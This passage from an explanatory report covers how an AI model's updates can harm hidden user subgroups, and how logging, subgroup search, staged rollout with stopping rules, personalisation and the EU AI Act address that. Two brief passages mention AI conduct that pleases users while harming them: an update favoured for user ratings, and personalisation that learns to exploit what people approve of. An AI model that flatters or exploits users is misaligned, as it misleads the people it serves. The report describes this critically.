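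Kallus's average effect on the worst-affected share is a compromise between the two rules. If the share is 100%, this is the ordinary average, and a smaller share gives more weight to the people who lose most. If we use each group's average effect in this example, the worst-affected 10% lose 2 points on average, while the worst-affected 20% gain 1.5. A company would therefore reject the change if it used the 10% share and accept it if it used the 20% share. Choosing the share is a value judgement, but this measure makes that judgement explicit.

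A worst-group rule can also block a change by chance when groups are small. If a company measures 20 groups of 40 users each, and every group has a true success rate of 0.60, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.46 on average. The company therefore needs to check the worst group's result on new data before rejecting the change.

*AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender that sends uncertain warnings from its A/B tests to people. A severe decline in a "guardrail" metric blocks the change, a moderate one leads to human review, and some metrics are only for monitoring. Each business area, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own thresholds. These would reveal harm to a hidden type of user only if the harm were large enough to affect the results for a whole business area, or if the company also divided those results by type of user.

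### Making hidden types visible

The easiest improvement is to log the probability of each action (its propensity) when the assistant chooses it, along with the model version. Analysts then don't have to estimate these probabilities later from incomplete data. The log should also record whether the system or the user made the choice, because nobody knows the true probability that a user would press a given button.

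To get known propensities, the company has to randomise some choices. It could ignore the button for a small share of users and toss a coin instead. Those users would succeed 60% of the time rather than 69%, so a test with 2,000 users per arm would produce about 360 fewer successful answers, and one with 105,000 per arm would produce about 18,900 fewer. Recording relevant traits can therefore prevent many failures. If overriding people's requests is unacceptable, the company can randomise a suggestion to use web search, though this measures the effect only on people who follow the suggestion.

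The most useful traits to ask about are those likely to change the effect of an action. For this assistant, the company would probably learn more by asking "Do you need current information or a short explanation?" than by asking for age and sex. It needs answers only from the people in its test, which limits both the cost and the personal data it holds.

#### Privacy

Some relevant traits are sensitive, such as health or ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) permits companies to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict and document access to the data, keep it from others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The permission covers all kinds of AI systems if the bias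 is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

Under the deletion rule, a company could use data on a sensitive trait to discover that an update harms a group, but it might not be able to keep that data to check whether later updates harm the same people.

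Logs are a privacy risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends redacting them and controlling access so that evaluation doesn't leak data. Redaction may also remove the words that would have revealed a user's type, so recording a few chosen traits is better than keeping full conversations in case they prove useful.

#### Searching for subgroups

If the company doesn't know which traits matter, it can search the log for groups that respond differently, but estimates for very small groups are unreliable. Suppose 1,000 users take part in a randomised test with success rates around 0.60. If the analyst divides them into 50 equal groups, the 95% margin of error for the effect in each group is about 43 percentage points. With two equal groups it is about 9 points, but two groups may be too broad to separate the people who gain from those who lose.

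*Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* addresses this trade-off for sequences of decisions. Its method accounts for uncertainty when dividing the population, to find groups in which it can confidently estimate the difference between a new policy and the current one. In the paper's experiments, the method accurately predicted differing effects in cases where other methods did poorly.

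A search can find only groups that the recorded traits describe. In a confounded log, some of those groups may differ only in who chose the tool. The company should therefore search one part of the data and test the result on another. If the log isn't randomised, the company should also confirm the result in an experiment.

### Staged release and stopping rules

A staged release gives the new policy to a few users, then gradually to more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends automatically returning to the old version after events such as a data leak or an unusual pattern of tool calls. Where full trials aren't feasible, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests limited rollouts with stopping criteria that the developer sets in advance, based on measures such as error rates, user satisfaction and safety incidents.

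Some developers first run the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes real requests but users don't see its answers. This can reveal factual errors without showing them to users, but it can't reveal how different types of user would respond.

The choice of early users also matters. If the company starts with volunteers and 80% of them are type P, the tool will seem 18 points better than direct answers. Choosing early users at random avoids this.

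Stopping rules based on averages can also miss harm to a minority. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and a check for harm halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of participants and had no effect on the rest. A standard stopping test ended the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation. A test on the harmed group alone would have ended it more than 99% of the time.

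The researchers developed a method called CLASH for cases where nobody knows which group to test. At each check, it:

1. predicts the treatment's effect on each participant from recorded traits, using a model fitted without that participant's own outcome;
2. converts the prediction and its uncertainty into a probability that the treatment harms the participant;
3. repeats the usual stopping test, giving more weight to participants with a higher probability of harm.

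Adam and colleagues applied CLASH to a technology company's A/B test of a software update on 500,000 users. The update made the user experience worse in four of eight regions, especially in one, and better in two. Results were checked after every 20,000 users. The standard test stopped after 60,000 users and CLASH after 40,000, as early as a test that used only data from the worst-affected region. Stopping 20,000 users sooner would have spared roughly 10,000 people the update, since about half the participants received it.

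This gain is useful, but the company had recorded the region. CLASH can't separate groups if no recorded trait is related to who is harmed. It also performed poorly in simulations with only 200 participants or as many as 500 traits.

Adam and colleagues don't intend the method to make the final decision. A company might stop a test for everyone if the harm is severe, stop it only for the affected group if the harm is mild, or continue the whole test if the expected benefit is much greater than the harm. If it stops the test in one region, it no longer assigns the update at random across all regions, so it has to reweight the data in the final analysis.

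A rule for stopping a deployment can catch only harm that affects the outcome it measures. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update after giving favourable user ratings more weight than testers' doubts. A rule that checks every subgroup for lower ratings would still miss harmful behaviour that users like.

### Personalisation and user choice

If two types need different actions, the company doesn't have to choose one action for everyone. It could predict each user's type and give P users the tool and Q users a direct answer. If the prediction is right with probability c for both types, the success rate is:

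0.5 × [0.8c + 0.5(1 − c)] + 0.5 × [0.7c + 0.4(1 − c)] = 0.45 + 0.3c

Perfect predictions of user type would give 75%. Any accuracy above 50% beats both fixed policies, but the company would need 80% accuracy to match the 69% that the search button already gives. If the mix changes so that 70% of users are type Q, a personalised policy needs more than 70% accuracy to beat direct answers for everyone.

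Alves and colleagues tested when personalised policies are worth trying. In one simulation with three categories of user, the treatment raised the success rate from 10% to 80% in the first category, had no effect in the second and lowered it from 80% to 10% in the third. If the categories are equally common, treating everyone or treating no one succeeds 47% of the time, while choosing the best action for each category succeeds 70% of the time. Offline evaluation using 3,000 randomised records correctly favoured the personalised policies. When no context was recorded, the best policy gave everyone the better action, so the benefit of personalisation depends on whether the differences between users are recorded.

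A button is often a reasonable alternative because it requires no profile of the user. But some people don't know which option suits them, and the gamblers in the casino example consistently chose the worse machine. Personalisation can help such people, but it requires more data, and a system that learns what each person approves of can also learn to exploit them. A company that already has a button people use well needs strong evidence before replacing it with a prediction. If a company has only a single default, offering a choice is an easy first improvement.

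### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some reporting by group for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment. An assistant that only answers general questions would probably fall outside both categories.

*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act requires a developer's technical documentation to give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The documentation must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts and include signed and dated test reports. Under *Article 13*, the instructions for organisations that use the system must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves developers some discretion.

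Article 10 is relevant to changes in the mix of users because it requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the place, setting and behaviour for which the developer intends the system. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing performance data while the system is in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

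Most of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

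The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72 itself, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty has little practical effect before these dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

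Developers still have little detailed guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development.

The law will help most with groups that developers already know about. A developer that doesn't know about types P and Q can report accuracy by age, sex and region and still miss them. Annex IV also requires accuracy figures, which don't by themselves show the effect of a change. If the company recorded types and launched "always tool", its documentation would show 80% success for type P and 40% for type Q. A reader would need the figures for the previous version to learn that type Q's success rate had fallen from 70%.
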